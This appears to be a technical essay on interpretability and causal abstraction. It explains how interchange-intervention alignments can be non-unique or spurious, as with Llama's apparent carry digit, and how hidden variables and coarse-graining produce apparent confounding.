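Even a perfect score may not single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for every match. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. They tested two algorithms for this task. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that the two statements are true. The other computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", then checks whether either is true.

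These two algorithms always give the same output but track different intermediate values. The first distinguishes the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with intermediate values of (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively, while the second has (0, 0) for both. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, so examining the network did not favour either one. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches between the network and the two algorithms, and they tested only two of the 56 algorithms of the permitted depth that give this output.

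When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of matches, though adding more than four gates made no clear further difference. Language models may also have fewer matches, since they have to do many things with the same units, but nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a model the size of Llama.

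How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may be content with any of the 159 matches. But "the network carries" sounds like a claim about what the network does, and such a claim loses much of its content if an incompatible one passes the same test.

### A map that does the adding

In these exhaustive searches, each coarse variable was a function of a group of individual units, but alignment maps allow many more possibilities. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs that task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem assumes that one can list the possible inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every answer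 is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps in order. Large language models nearly meet these conditions.

An example shows why we should expect this result. Because no two prompts have the same activations, an unrestricted map can work like a codebook. Suppose it translates the activations for 27 + 64 into "carry 1, prompt 501" and those for 18 + 11 into "carry 0, prompt 502". Swapping the second carry into the first code gives "carry 0, prompt 501", a code that no prompt has. Since nothing restricts which activations this new code translates back into, the map can contain all the arithmetic and supply activations that simply make the network print 81.

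The same approach also works for implausible methods of addition. For example, we can add two numbers correctly by splitting the first into an even part and a remainder p, which is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even, and then summing the even part, p and the second number. If we replace the p of 27 + 64, which is 1, with the p of 18 + 11, which is 0, this method predicts 26 + 0 + 64 = 90. A different codebook will translate the swapped code into activations that make the model output 90. A perfect score with an unrestricted map therefore gives us no reason to prefer the carry to p.

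The theorem guarantees only that suitable maps exist. To see whether a search would find them, the researchers used neural networks as alignment maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the two names appear. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training.

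With rotations, by contrast, scores on that model rose roughly in step with its performance, which suggests that they depended more on what the model had learned. In an experiment on a small network that compares pairs of objects, scores fell sharply in the third layer with rotations but not with the more flexible maps. The choice of map can therefore affect conclusions about where in a network a variable is located, such as whether the third layer still holds the relevant variables in usable form.

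The flexible maps scored well on unseen sentences with familiar names but poorly on sentences with names absent from the training set. They had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read off the order. Testing on new sentences can reveal this problem only if the names are also new.

### A carry that Llama does not need

A natural way to keep a codebook out of the map is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which are too simple to contain one. Llama's carry digit was a test of this restriction. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find the digit, but Sutter and colleagues used a slightly richer class of maps, in which a rotation is followed by an invertible linear map on two of the new coordinates. Swapping one of those two coordinates then changed Llama's answers much as the carry hypothesis predicts.

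They argue that this alignment is spurious. To see how that could be, add two activations to the toy network. Let h₅ be 1 if the sum has a carry and 0 otherwise, and let no later step read it. Let h₆ be 0 on every prompt, but let the network add it to the number of tens, which is now h₃ + h₁ − h₂ + h₆. The network's answers are the same as before. Now use the linear alignment map

u = h₅, v = h₆ − h₅,

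and swap u. For 27 + 64 we have h₅ = 1 and h₆ = 0, so u = 1 and v = −1. For 18 + 11 both u and v are 0. Putting the source's u into the base gives u = 0 and v = −1, and converting back gives h₅ = 0 and h₆ = −1. The network prints 8 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 8 tens and a 1, which makes 81. Swapping in the other direction gives 39, and swapping between sums with the same carry changes nothing. The score is 100%.

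The real carry, h₁ − h₂, was 1 throughout. The alignment map took information from h₅, which the network does not use, and used it to change h₆, which is constant in normal operation.

Sutter and colleagues call h₅ a discriminative direction, because it separates the inputs, and h₆ a steering direction, because moving along it changes the output. An alignment that joins a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction is a "parasite feature". They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also do this. A rotation fails in the toy network because it can't stretch anything. At any angle, swapping a single rotated coordinate moves h₆ by at most half a unit, but the answer requires a change of a whole unit.

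They first tried the method on a rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". In the billion-parameter version of Pythia, they found an alignment under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the predicted verb form. The model represents both gender and number, and the alignment map supplied the connection between them.

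For Llama's carry they ran three further checks in or around the layer where the alignment worked best.

In one experiment, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated prompts with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that raised or lowered the answer by ten. All the unaltered prompts lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The toy network has the same layout, because h₆ is 0 with or without a carry. In the same plot for ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

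Deleting the two-dimensional carry subspace lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces in the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The carry subspace therefore mattered slightly more than a random one, but the effect was tiny. If Llama had relied on this subspace for the carry and had no substitute, it would have failed on the roughly 45% of random-digit sums that need a carry.

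Finally, they kept the direction that separates carrying from non-carrying sums and searched for maps that would shift the answer by a number other than ten. They found these too, and easily. No method of addition carries a seven, for example, so this result counts heavily against reading the shift of ten as a carry.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sometimes make up for a missing component, so a small drop in accuracy after the deletion doesn't prove that the model never used the subspace. Still, the deletion result and the other two checks together are good evidence that this alignment doesn't describe how Llama adds. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps in a form that no linear map can pick out.

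Researchers also disagree about what makes an alignment spurious. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which the steering direction is dormant in normal operation, as h₆ is. Wu and colleagues replied that an alignment isn't wrong merely because it uses directions that later layers ignore, since a genuine representation may lie partly along them. Sutter and colleagues' argument relies instead on the two directions being causally unrelated, and the steering direction may well be active in normal operation. But they concede that "causally unrelated" is hard to define inside a network. English grammar settles the question for gender and verb number, but a carry and a shift of ten ought to be related in any network that carries, so a claim that they are unrelated has to rest on experiments.

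### Which maps to allow

Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before language models existed. If any mapping between physical states and computational states counts, almost any object performs almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply that debate to neural networks. They propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a change of coordinates from a suitable class. They leave the class open, but argue that the choice should depend on what we want from a computational explanation, and that generalization and prediction are the best guides.

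Geiger and colleagues give an example that shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a circuit has to decide whether the symbols match in both of two pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Another circuit might store whether the first pair matches, and store the final answer directly. Those two values determine whether the second pair matches, so an invertible change of coordinates turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. But the circuit has no component that checks the second pair on its own. To simulate an intervention on one step of the algorithm, we may have to rewire the circuit so that a component computes a different function. They ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit implements the algorithm.

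Most research on language models allows only linear maps, usually because a variable that a linear map can extract is probably also easy for later parts of the network to extract. Geiger and colleagues report an encouraging case in a network trained on this same comparison task. Earlier work had found no groups of individual units that matched the obvious algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal it. They also mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, which no linear map can separate. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model.

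Limiting the maps removes the codebooks but not parasite features, because the map that joined h₅ to h₆ was linear. Their criteria for representation are more useful here. Something inside a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and it could misrepresent the property. In the enlarged toy network, h₅ carries perfect information about the carry digit, but the network never uses it. Deleting h₅ and h₆ reveals this, but the swaps alone can't, because a swap forces h₅ to have an effect it doesn't otherwise have.

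### Nothing unrecorded

A hidden common cause misleads people who infer effects from correlations. The researchers in these studies instead changed the activations and observed the result, so the effects they measured are real. The swap in the enlarged toy network turns 91 into 81, but it is a mistake to say that the swap changed the carry.

The ones digits are a common cause of h₅ and the real carry in that network, which is why h₅ could stand in for the carry in every swap. But this common cause isn't hidden, since the ones digits are in the prompt. Adding a hidden variable to the network's graph would not improve the alignment, and proving that there are no hidden variables would not show that the alignment is wrong.

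The compatibility tests from the triangle game would not help either, because we already know the correct graph of the whole network, including the prompt. The activations would pass every valid test of that graph whether or not Llama uses a carry digit.

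## A network recorded only in part

When the records include the prompt and every activation, nothing inside an ordinary network can be a hidden common cause. But researchers often record much less. They may save the activations of only one layer, keep the outputs of a few components and discard the prompts, or use a model through a website that shows only its answers. Whatever they leave out is hidden in the sense of compatibility theory, and it may influence several of the variables they kept.

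### Dropping units and merging them

A constructive abstraction, such as the schoolchild's description of the toy adder, also leaves out detail, but not always by removing variables. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build the coarse-graining behind any such description. *Marginalising* removes some variables and connects their parents directly to their children. *Merging variables* replaces each group of remaining variables with one variable, whose value lists the values of the group. *Merging values* then treats some of those lists as the same value. In the toy adder, we merge h₁ and h₂ into a pair and then treat all nine pairs from (1, 0) to (9, 8) as "carry 1".

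Their worked example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three middle units:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂.

The output is half the sum of the three middle units. For the inputs 3 and 1, the middle units are (2, 0, 4) and the output is 3. If we marginalise y₃, the output takes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. We then merge y₁ and y₂ into a pair, and finally keep only whether y₁ is positive, which shows whether x₁ is larger. The simplified model checks which input is larger and outputs it.

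Merging values can discard too much information. The simplified model gives the right output for every input, but it does not match the network under every swap. Suppose we run the network on (3, 1) and replace its pair (2, 0) with (8, 0), the pair it has on (9, 1). The first number is larger in both cases, so the simplified model predicts that the output will stay at 3, but the network outputs (8 + 0 + 4)/2 = 6. The simplified model therefore does not meet Geiger and colleagues' definition of a constructive abstraction, which requires matching interventions to have matching effects, although they call it one.

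This example has no hidden common cause. The dropped unit, y₃, influences only the output and can be calculated from the inputs. The merged units are still recorded as a pair.

Suppose we draw x₁ and x₂ at random and record only the middle units. Then y₁ and y₂ are never both positive, although neither influences the other. The pattern comes from the inputs, which we did not record, so they are hidden common causes, as temperature was for sales and crime. If we had merged x₁ and x₂ into a pair instead of dropping them, the pair would still be in the records. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their framework because they study deterministic networks, so hidden common causes of this kind appear only once we add a distribution over inputs.

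Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, prove that we can drop two kinds of variables from a model and still predict the effects of interventions on the variables that remain. We can drop variables that affect nothing else in the model and, if the graph has no loops, variables that nobody will intervene on. We can drop the unit y₃ if nobody will intervene on it. But if somebody sets y₃ to 0 on the input (3, 1), the output falls to 1, and the smaller model has no intervention that corresponds to this change.

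By this standard, we can safely drop even a common cause. A model of sales and crime that omits temperature can still predict that crime will be high on 40% of days once somebody shuts the shops. But the model must allow its noise terms, which stand for whatever the graph leaves out, to depend on one another, because the influence of temperature now appears as a correlation between them. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that dropping a common parent will generally make its children's noise terms dependent, and that their result would fail if we required independence.

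### Three heads and three tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head is a component that carries information from one token's position to another's. Suppose somebody makes the following claim about three heads in the same layer. The output of head A depends only on tokens 1 and 2, the output of head B only on tokens 2 and 3, and the output of head C only on tokens 1 and 3. To test this, we run the model on many three-token prompts, choosing each token independently at random. We reduce each head's output to 0 or 1, for instance by noting whether a particular activation is positive. (The example is invented, to show how such a test would work.)

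If we keep the heads' outputs but not the prompts, the claim describes the triangle graph, where each token is a hidden cause that influences two of the three heads. The impossibility proof for Ann, Bob and Cara therefore applies unchanged. If all three heads output 0 on half of the prompts and all three output 1 on the other half, the claim is false.

The inequality from the triangle game also applies to less extreme results. Suppose the heads all agree on 70% of prompts, with 000 and 111 equally common and the other six combinations equally common. Then E[AC] + E[BC] is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the claim is again false.

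When the three heads agree perfectly, we can also identify what is wrong with the claim. At least one token must affect all three heads, although we can't tell from the outputs which one. This follows from a result cited in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) that variables can be perfectly correlated only if a single common cause influences all of them.

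Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, proves that perfect correlation is also impossible among more than three heads, as long as no hidden cause influences all of the recorded variables. For example, twelve heads might read twelve independent tokens, with each head ignoring a different token and using the other eleven. If each head outputs 0 and 1 equally often, Evans's bound implies that some pair of heads must disagree on at least 1/48 of prompts. That is a small fraction, but with enough prompts we could detect whether the disagreement is missing.

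The test depends on the three heads being in the same layer. If head B came later and could use head A's output, the graph would have an extra arrow from A to B and would no longer rule out any distribution. The same happens in the game if Bob can hear Ann's announcement. Ann can announce a number she shares with Cara, so that Bob and Cara both know it. Bob and Cara also share a list, drawn afresh each round, that gives a pair of numbers for each announcement Ann might make. Both look up the pair for Ann's announcement, and Bob announces the first number and Cara the second. With the right probabilities for Ann's number and for the list, they can produce any distribution of announcements.

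The tokens also have to be independent, which they are not in ordinary text. Suppose half of the prompts are "New York City" and half are "Los Angeles County", with each word a single token. Any two of the words identify the prompt, so all three heads can agree every time even though each depends on only two tokens. Whatever selects the prompt is a common cause of all three tokens, and through them of all three heads. Random tokens avoid this problem, but most of the resulting prompts will be nonsense.

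The variation must also come from the prompts. An ordinary network has the same activations every time it runs on the same full input, so if we run it on "New York City" a thousand times, we get the same three outputs each time. Like "always 000", this constant result is compatible with the triangle and with every other graph. The probabilities in the test are therefore frequencies over many prompts, and we can't use the test to learn how the network processed a single one.

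If we can choose the prompts, we have a better way to test whether head A ignores token 3. We run the network twice, changing token 3 but keeping tokens 1 and 2 the same. If the head's output changes, it does not ignore token 3.

Changing a token can also reveal mistakes that the triangle test misses. Suppose each token is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Head A outputs 1 if an odd number of the three tokens are 1, head B copies token 2, and head C copies token 1. All eight combinations of outputs are equally common, just as if Ann, Bob and Cara had each tossed a private coin, so the outputs are compatible with the triangle. But head A depends on all three tokens, and changing token 3 always reverses its output.

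If each token had only two possible values, we could settle the whole claim with twelve such comparisons, four for each head. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token prompts, too many to try. If we test some of them and find no change, that is evidence for the claim but not proof.

Overwriting the output of one head would not help in the same way, because it has no effect on other heads in the same layer. Zamora and colleagues had this problem in the triangle and intervened on the sources instead. In this example the sources are the tokens, which are easy to change.

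The triangle test would be most useful to someone who has the heads' outputs but not the prompts, perhaps because another team deleted the prompts for privacy. But those prompts were probably ordinary text, whose tokens are not independent, so the test seems to have limited practical use for this kind of claim.

### A hidden step between input and output

People who use a model through a website see only its input and output. Suppose they want to know whether the model has some intermediate step, such as computing a carry. The graph is input → step → output, with the step hidden. Unlike the tokens in the last example, this hidden variable has a parent, the input.

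Evans gives a way to simplify such graphs without changing which distributions over the recorded variables they allow. It has three rules.

1. If a hidden variable has parents, draw an arrow from each parent to each of the hidden variable's children, and then delete the arrows into the hidden variable. What remains of it is its own noise, the part that its parents don't determine.

2. If one parentless hidden variable influences all the children of another, delete the other. We can bundle the two into a single variable.

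3. If a parentless hidden variable has only one child, delete it. It is just noise in that child's mechanism, like morning dew on the lawn.

To apply these rules to input → step → output, we first add a direct arrow from input to output and remove the arrow from input to step. The step is now a parentless cause with only one child, the output, so we can delete it. This leaves input → output, which allows any distribution over the two variables.

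The original graph therefore allows any distribution too, and no amount of input-output data can show whether the hidden step occurs. For example, a network that had memorised the answer to every two-digit sum would give the same answers as one that added by carrying digits.

Conversely, in any model with a direct arrow from input to output, we can insert a hidden step that copies the input. The output then depends on the copy exactly as it used to depend on the input. Evans's proof uses this construction, giving the hidden variable a value that lists the values of all its parents and its own noise. This works because the graph places no limit on how many values a hidden variable can have.

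The noise matters when a hidden variable has more than one child. Suppose x is a recorded input, e is random noise, and the network computes a hidden unit u = x + e and two recorded units y₁ = u and y₂ = 2u. If we drop u, the reduced graph has arrows from x to y₁ and y₂, and e is a hidden common cause of y₁ and y₂. Noise like this occurs in networks that use dropout, a training method that switches units off at random.

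A trained network usually has no such noise when it runs normally. In the example, e is then always 0, so y₁ = x and y₂ = 2x, and no hidden common cause remains. A dropped unit between recorded ones therefore leaves a hidden common cause only if the unit is noisy or also has an unrecorded input. The three tokens remained in the graph because they had no recorded parents and each influenced two heads.

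The rules can also show that a set of records is useless for testing a graph. In the network that finds the larger number, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both parents of all three middle units. If we record only the middle units, we can combine the two inputs into one hidden cause that influences all three. That graph allows any distribution over them, so the records cannot rule it out.

We can simplify any graph by applying the rules repeatedly, however many hidden layers it has. The result contains the recorded variables, any arrows between them, and any parentless hidden causes that each influence at least two recorded variables. For example, a network with a hundred layers reduces to a single arrow if we record only its input and output. Only finitely many simplified graphs are possible for a given set of recorded variables.

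### A step that is too small

A hidden step with fewer possible values than the input can't copy it. Suppose there are four possible inputs, and someone claims that the input affects the output only through a hidden step that is either 0 or 1. If the output always identifies the input, the claim must be false, because two values can't distinguish four inputs.

The claim can also fail when the output identifies the input only some of the time. Let q(x | h) be the probability that the output identifies the input as x when the hidden step has the value h. For a given input x, the chance of a correct answer is a weighted average of q(x | 0) and q(x | 1), so it is at most their sum. Over the four inputs, these sums add up to at most 2, because the probabilities for each value of h add up to at most 1. The average chance of a correct answer is therefore at most 2/4, or 50%. For a step with k values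 and n equally common inputs, the same argument gives a limit of k/n.

Such limits can also be stated in bits. *Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2021) uses the entropy of a variable to measure how much information can travel along the paths through it. In one of its example graphs, the information that A carries about X, Y and Z together cannot exceed the entropy of X. X is recorded in that graph, but the same reasoning works for a hidden step if the hypothesis limits its values. A step that is either 0 or 1 has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it cannot carry the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally common inputs every time.

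For this example, the entropy test is weaker than the limit on correct answers. Suppose the output is correct 60% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other three inputs. It carries about 0.4 bits about the input, well below the 1-bit limit, so it passes the entropy test. But 60% exceeds the 50% limit on correct answers, so the one-bit claim is false.

Entropy tests have an advantage in larger graphs, where a complete analysis is hard. A full search for entropy inequalities becomes essentially intractable with more than six or seven variables, counting the hidden ones. The method in *Entropic Inequality Constraints* is practical to compute but finds fewer constraints. It finds none for the triangle, although the triangle does have entropy constraints.

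We can apply the same idea to the carry by fixing the tens digits at 2 and 6 and trying every pair of ones digits. If the ones digits affect the number of tens in the answer only through a one-bit carry, and the network has no noise, that number can take at most two values. For a model that adds correctly, these are 8 and 9. If the model made a mistake and produced a third value, the one-bit claim would be false. But passing this test is no evidence for a carry, because every model that adds correctly passes it, including one that has memorised the answers.

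The limit has to come from the hypothesis because the hardware doesn't impose a low enough one. A single activation stored as a 16-bit number can take tens of thousands of values, more than enough to identify four inputs. However, Evans warns that assumptions about hidden variables can add constraints that reflect only an arbitrary, untested choice. If a model fails the one-bit test, the step may still exist but contain more than one bit. For example, it might hold the whole sum of the ones digits instead of only the carry.

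### Intervening on what is recorded

The tests so far have mostly used passive records, but compatibility theory also covers experiments. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that if researchers can intervene on any of the recorded variables, two causal graphs remain indistinguishable exactly when Evans's rules reduce them to the same graph. Their proof assumes that the time order of the recorded variables is known, as it usually is in a neural network from the order of the layers.

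With two recorded variables in a known order, there are four reduced graphs, because the earlier variable may or may not influence the later one and the two may or may not share a hidden cause. Passive records can distinguish only the graph with no connection, because each of the other three allows any distribution. Interventions can distinguish all four. With three recorded variables in a known order there are 72 reduced graphs, and with four there are 7,232.

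The theorem holds for experiments of different strengths. In the most informative kind, researchers record the natural value of each variable and then replace it before it affects anything else. This is hard to do with people, but in a network it only requires saving an activation and overwriting it. In a weaker kind, researchers can record a variable or set it, but not both in the same run. The theorem still holds if they can set each variable to only one value. Ansanelli and colleagues give the example of a study that can ask people to stop smoking but not to start. Similarly, interpretability researchers who "ablate" activations set them only to zero.

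Researchers can distinguish the same graphs with these weaker experiments as with the strongest kind if they try every choice of which variables to set and which to leave alone. There are 8 such choices for three heads and 4,096 for twelve. Ansanelli and colleagues leave open whether a less demanding set of experiments would also be enough. The theorem guarantees that if two reduced graphs differ, some choice of mechanisms on one of them would give results that the other could not match. It does not guarantee that researchers can identify the graph of a particular network.

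This result corrects Evans's earlier claim that some pairs of different reduced graphs would look the same under every intervention. The three-head example illustrates the mistake if we place B in a later layer, where it can use A's output. Each token still influences only two heads. As the shared list showed, this graph allows any distribution over the outputs, including perfect agreement.

Suppose the heads agree on every prompt and output 0 and 1 equally often. We then overwrite head A's output with 0 on every prompt, and find that B and C still always agree and still output 0 and 1 equally often. The graph is compatible with either result alone, but not with both.

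After the overwriting, B depends only on tokens 2 and 3, while C depends on tokens 1 and 3. They share only token 3, so they can agree every time only if token 3 alone determines both outputs. Overwriting A doesn't affect C, so token 3 alone must also have determined C's output in the ordinary runs. Head A doesn't depend on token 3, so in those runs A and C would have been independent and would have disagreed half the time. But they never disagreed, so at least one token must influence all three heads.

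Evans considered each intervention separately and found that the graph with a cause common to all three variables and the graph with only pairwise common causes could each match any result. Ansanelli and colleagues point out that the same mechanisms must produce all the results. Comparing passive observations with the results of interventions is therefore another compatibility test, and it can rule out graphs that pass every test on passive observations alone.

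Even these experiments can't confirm a hidden step between input and output. With or without that step, the graph reduces to a single arrow from input to output, so interventions on the input and output can't distinguish the two cases. To find out whether a model computes a carry, researchers have to record or change something inside it, which somebody using it through a website cannot do.

Ansanelli and colleagues leave to future work any experiment that sends different values of the same variable to different children. Interpretability researchers already do this in neural networks, where they call it path patching. One later unit receives the original activation and another receives a replacement. Ansanelli and colleagues expect that such experiments would not separate graphs with the same reduced form, but they have not proved it.

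## Total sales and revenue: apparent confounding without a hidden cause

Discarded prompts can act as hidden common causes, and a compatibility test may reveal them. Coarse-graining can produce the same signs of confounding in a system with no hidden common cause. The detail that a coarse variable leaves out may alone make the results of an experiment on it differ from the observational data, or make two variables correlated when they should be independent.

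### Two shop owners

Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, describe two identical shops that each sell two products. Sales of the two products are independent, and each product has its own price. For illustration, suppose the products cost $1 and $3, and weekly sales of each follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If X₁ is sales of the cheaper product and X₂ is sales of the more expensive one, total sales are T = X₁ + X₂ and revenue is R = X₁ + 3X₂.

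The owners want to know how revenue depends on total sales. An average week has 200 sales and brings in $400. In weeks with 220 sales, the extra 20 split equally between the two products on average, because the products' sales are equally variable. Revenue in those weeks averages 110 + 3 × 110 = $440, so in the ordinary records each extra sale goes with an extra $2.

Both owners now experiment by setting total sales to 220. Owner A picks an ordinary week with 220 sales at random and makes sure the shop sells the same number of each product as in that week. Revenue again averages $440. Owner B lets the cheap product sell as usual and advertises the expensive one until total sales reach 220. The cheap product still averages 100, so the expensive one averages 120, and revenue averages 100 + 3 × 120 = $460. Owner B concludes that each extra sale brings in $3.

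Total sales and revenue look confounded to Owner B, as ice cream sales and crime did when nobody recorded the temperature, but here nothing influences the sales of both products. At 220 total sales, revenue averages $440 in the ordinary records but $460 in the experiment. Owner B might wrongly attribute the mismatch to a local festival that brings in more customers who each spend less. Owner A, who has an identical shop, finds no mismatch.

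Rewriting the revenue formula shows where Owner B's mismatch comes from:

R = 3T − 2X₁.

In Owner B's experiment, X₁ doesn't depend on the chosen total, so the term −2X₁ behaves like noise. In ordinary weeks, T includes X₁, so weeks with higher totals tend to have more cheap sales. The term then lowers revenue by an average of $1 per extra sale, which reduces the slope from 3 to the observed 2. A hidden common cause would also appear as a noise term correlated with T, but X₁ is one of the two numbers that make up T and is recorded on the receipts.

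The shop can reach 220 in other ways. If a fraction w of the extra sales comes from the expensive product, each extra sale brings in 1 + 2w dollars on average. The effect of total sales on revenue therefore depends on how the shop changes the total.

### Macro-confounding and natural interventions

Zhu and colleagues attach to each intervention on a coarse variable a probability distribution over the fine variables. For "set T to 220", every pair of sales figures in the distribution must add up to 220. Given one such distribution for each possible total, there is *macro-confounding* if

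P(R | T = t) ≠ P(R | do(T = t))

for at least one total t. Owner B's method produces macro-confounding and Owner A's doesn't. The definition compares whole distributions, so equal averages are not enough. At a total of 200, both methods give an average of $400, but the standard deviation of revenue is about $14 with Owner A's method and $20 with Owner B's. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the fine variables being combined don't influence one another.

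A *natural macro-intervention* draws the fine variables from the distribution they have in the ordinary records when the coarse variable has the chosen value. This is what Owner A did. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the fine cause and the fine effect are unconfounded, a natural macro-intervention never produces macro-confounding. Writing x for a pair of sales figures, the proof takes one line:

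P(R | do(T = t)) = Σ_x P(R | do(x)) P(x | t) = Σ_x P(R | x) P(x | t) = P(R | T = t).

The second equality replaces setting x with observing x, which is valid because nothing confounds the fine variables. The third holds because x determines the total.

Owner A doesn't need to know the prices to do this, only that sales and revenue are unconfounded at the level of individual products. But the answer depends on how much each product's sales vary. If the variance of the expensive product's sales tripled, that product would make up more of the sales in ordinary high-sales weeks, and the slope under a natural intervention would rise from 2 to 2.5 even though neither price had changed. The method can also take a lot of work, since a large retailer would have to hit a randomly drawn target for each of thousands of products.

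A natural macro-intervention is also not always the obvious one to make. Zhu and colleagues imagine a company expanding into a country where customers buy the same mix of products, which raises all sales by the same percentage. Suppose the cheap product averages 300 sales and the expensive one 100, with equal variances as before. A 10% expansion adds 30 cheap sales and 10 expensive ones, worth $60, or $1.50 per extra sale. The ordinary records still show $2 per extra sale, so this sensible expansion looks confounded.

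Some coarse variables avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues give the example of volume and pressure in a system at equilibrium, where the detailed states have the same distribution whether someone sets the value or observes it.

### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is the familiar example of this problem. It adds together LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give invented figures in which the total is "medium" if exactly one of the two is high. The probability of heart disease is 80% if only LDL is high and 10% if only HDL is high. Their figures imply a rate of about 61% among all people with a medium total, because more of them have high LDL than high HDL.

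Researchers who set total cholesterol to medium in a trial could find a rate of 80% or 10%, depending on the drug. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the researchers had set the total. Anyone who compared either result with the 61% might look for a hidden common cause, such as exercise.

The matching condition for a causal abstraction requires two fine states with the same coarse value to have the same coarse effects, so it would exclude total cholesterol from the start. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. They note that researchers generally assume it, although it is hard to verify without the true model and likely to fail when people compress data without checking for it.

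### A real hidden cause can disappear

Coarse-graining can also mask a real hidden common cause. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a shop runs a promotion, and each customer who buys an item at a reduced price also buys one at full price. The promotion influences both full-price sales and revenue. Suppose the full prices are still $1 and $3 and every promoted item costs 50 cents. In the ordinary records, each extra full-price sale goes with $2.50 in additional revenue, on average $2 for the item itself and 50 cents for the promoted item.

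If the owner forces full-price sales up and leaves the promotion alone, the extra 50 cents doesn't appear. But the owner can still earn 1 + 2 × 0.75 = $2.50 per extra sale by getting three quarters of those sales from the expensive product. If the split also varies randomly by a suitable amount, the whole distribution of revenue matches the ordinary records. By the definition above, there is no macro-confounding in that case, although the promotion is still a common cause. This match requires the products to have different full prices. If both cost $2, each forced sale brings in $2 however the owner divides the sales between them.

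### Losing an independence

Many compatibility tests rely on independence relations instead of experiments, and coarse-graining can also break these relations. Let X take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, let Y copy X, and let Z copy Y. The graph is the chain X → Y → Z, which requires X and Z to be independent given Y. They are, because Y determines both X and Z. If Y is 2, for example, X and Z must also be 2.

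Now suppose the records show only whether Y was even or odd. Among the even cases, X and Z are both 0 half the time and both 2 the other half. They always agree, whereas independent variables with these frequencies would agree only half the time. Someone who tests the chain from X through the parity to Z will find that it fails, and may add a hidden common cause of X and Z or an arrow that bypasses the parity. The fine system has neither. Y determines whether Z is 0 or 2, but Y is even in both cases, so the parity doesn't distinguish them.

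Xia and Bareinboim give a less artificial example. An insurance company influences whether a claim succeeds only through the plan it sells. There are two cheap plans, one of which pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. Among cheap plans, one company mostly sells the first and its rival mostly sells the second. An analyst who records only that a plan is cheap would calculate that 74% of claims on cheap plans succeed at the first company and 26% at the second. The company would then appear to influence claims by some route other than the plan, although it does not. The same illusion can mislead any test of whether a coarse variable carries an input's whole effect.

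Xia and Bareinboim's remedy is to split the plan into a recorded part, "cheap" or "expensive", and an unobserved part that holds the lost detail. The unobserved part looks very much like a latent variable in their coarse model, although anyone with the policy documents can look up its value.

When an independence fails, interventions on the middle of a chain also become ambiguous. A natural intervention that makes Y even sets it to 0 or 2 with equal chance. But among cases where X is 0, every even Y in the ordinary records is 0, so a natural intervention for those cases would always set Y to 0, which has a different effect on Z. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same effect on the coarse Z exactly when the coarse X and coarse Z are independent given the coarse Y, which we can check from the coarse records alone. If they are not independent, the coarse graph needs an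 extra arrow from X to Z.

Only coarse-graining Y causes this problem. If we replace X or Z with its parity and keep Y in full, X and Z remain independent given Y, because functions of independent variables are independent. Similarly, reducing each attention head's output to 0 or 1 did not invalidate the triangle test, because the reduction can count as part of the head's mechanism.

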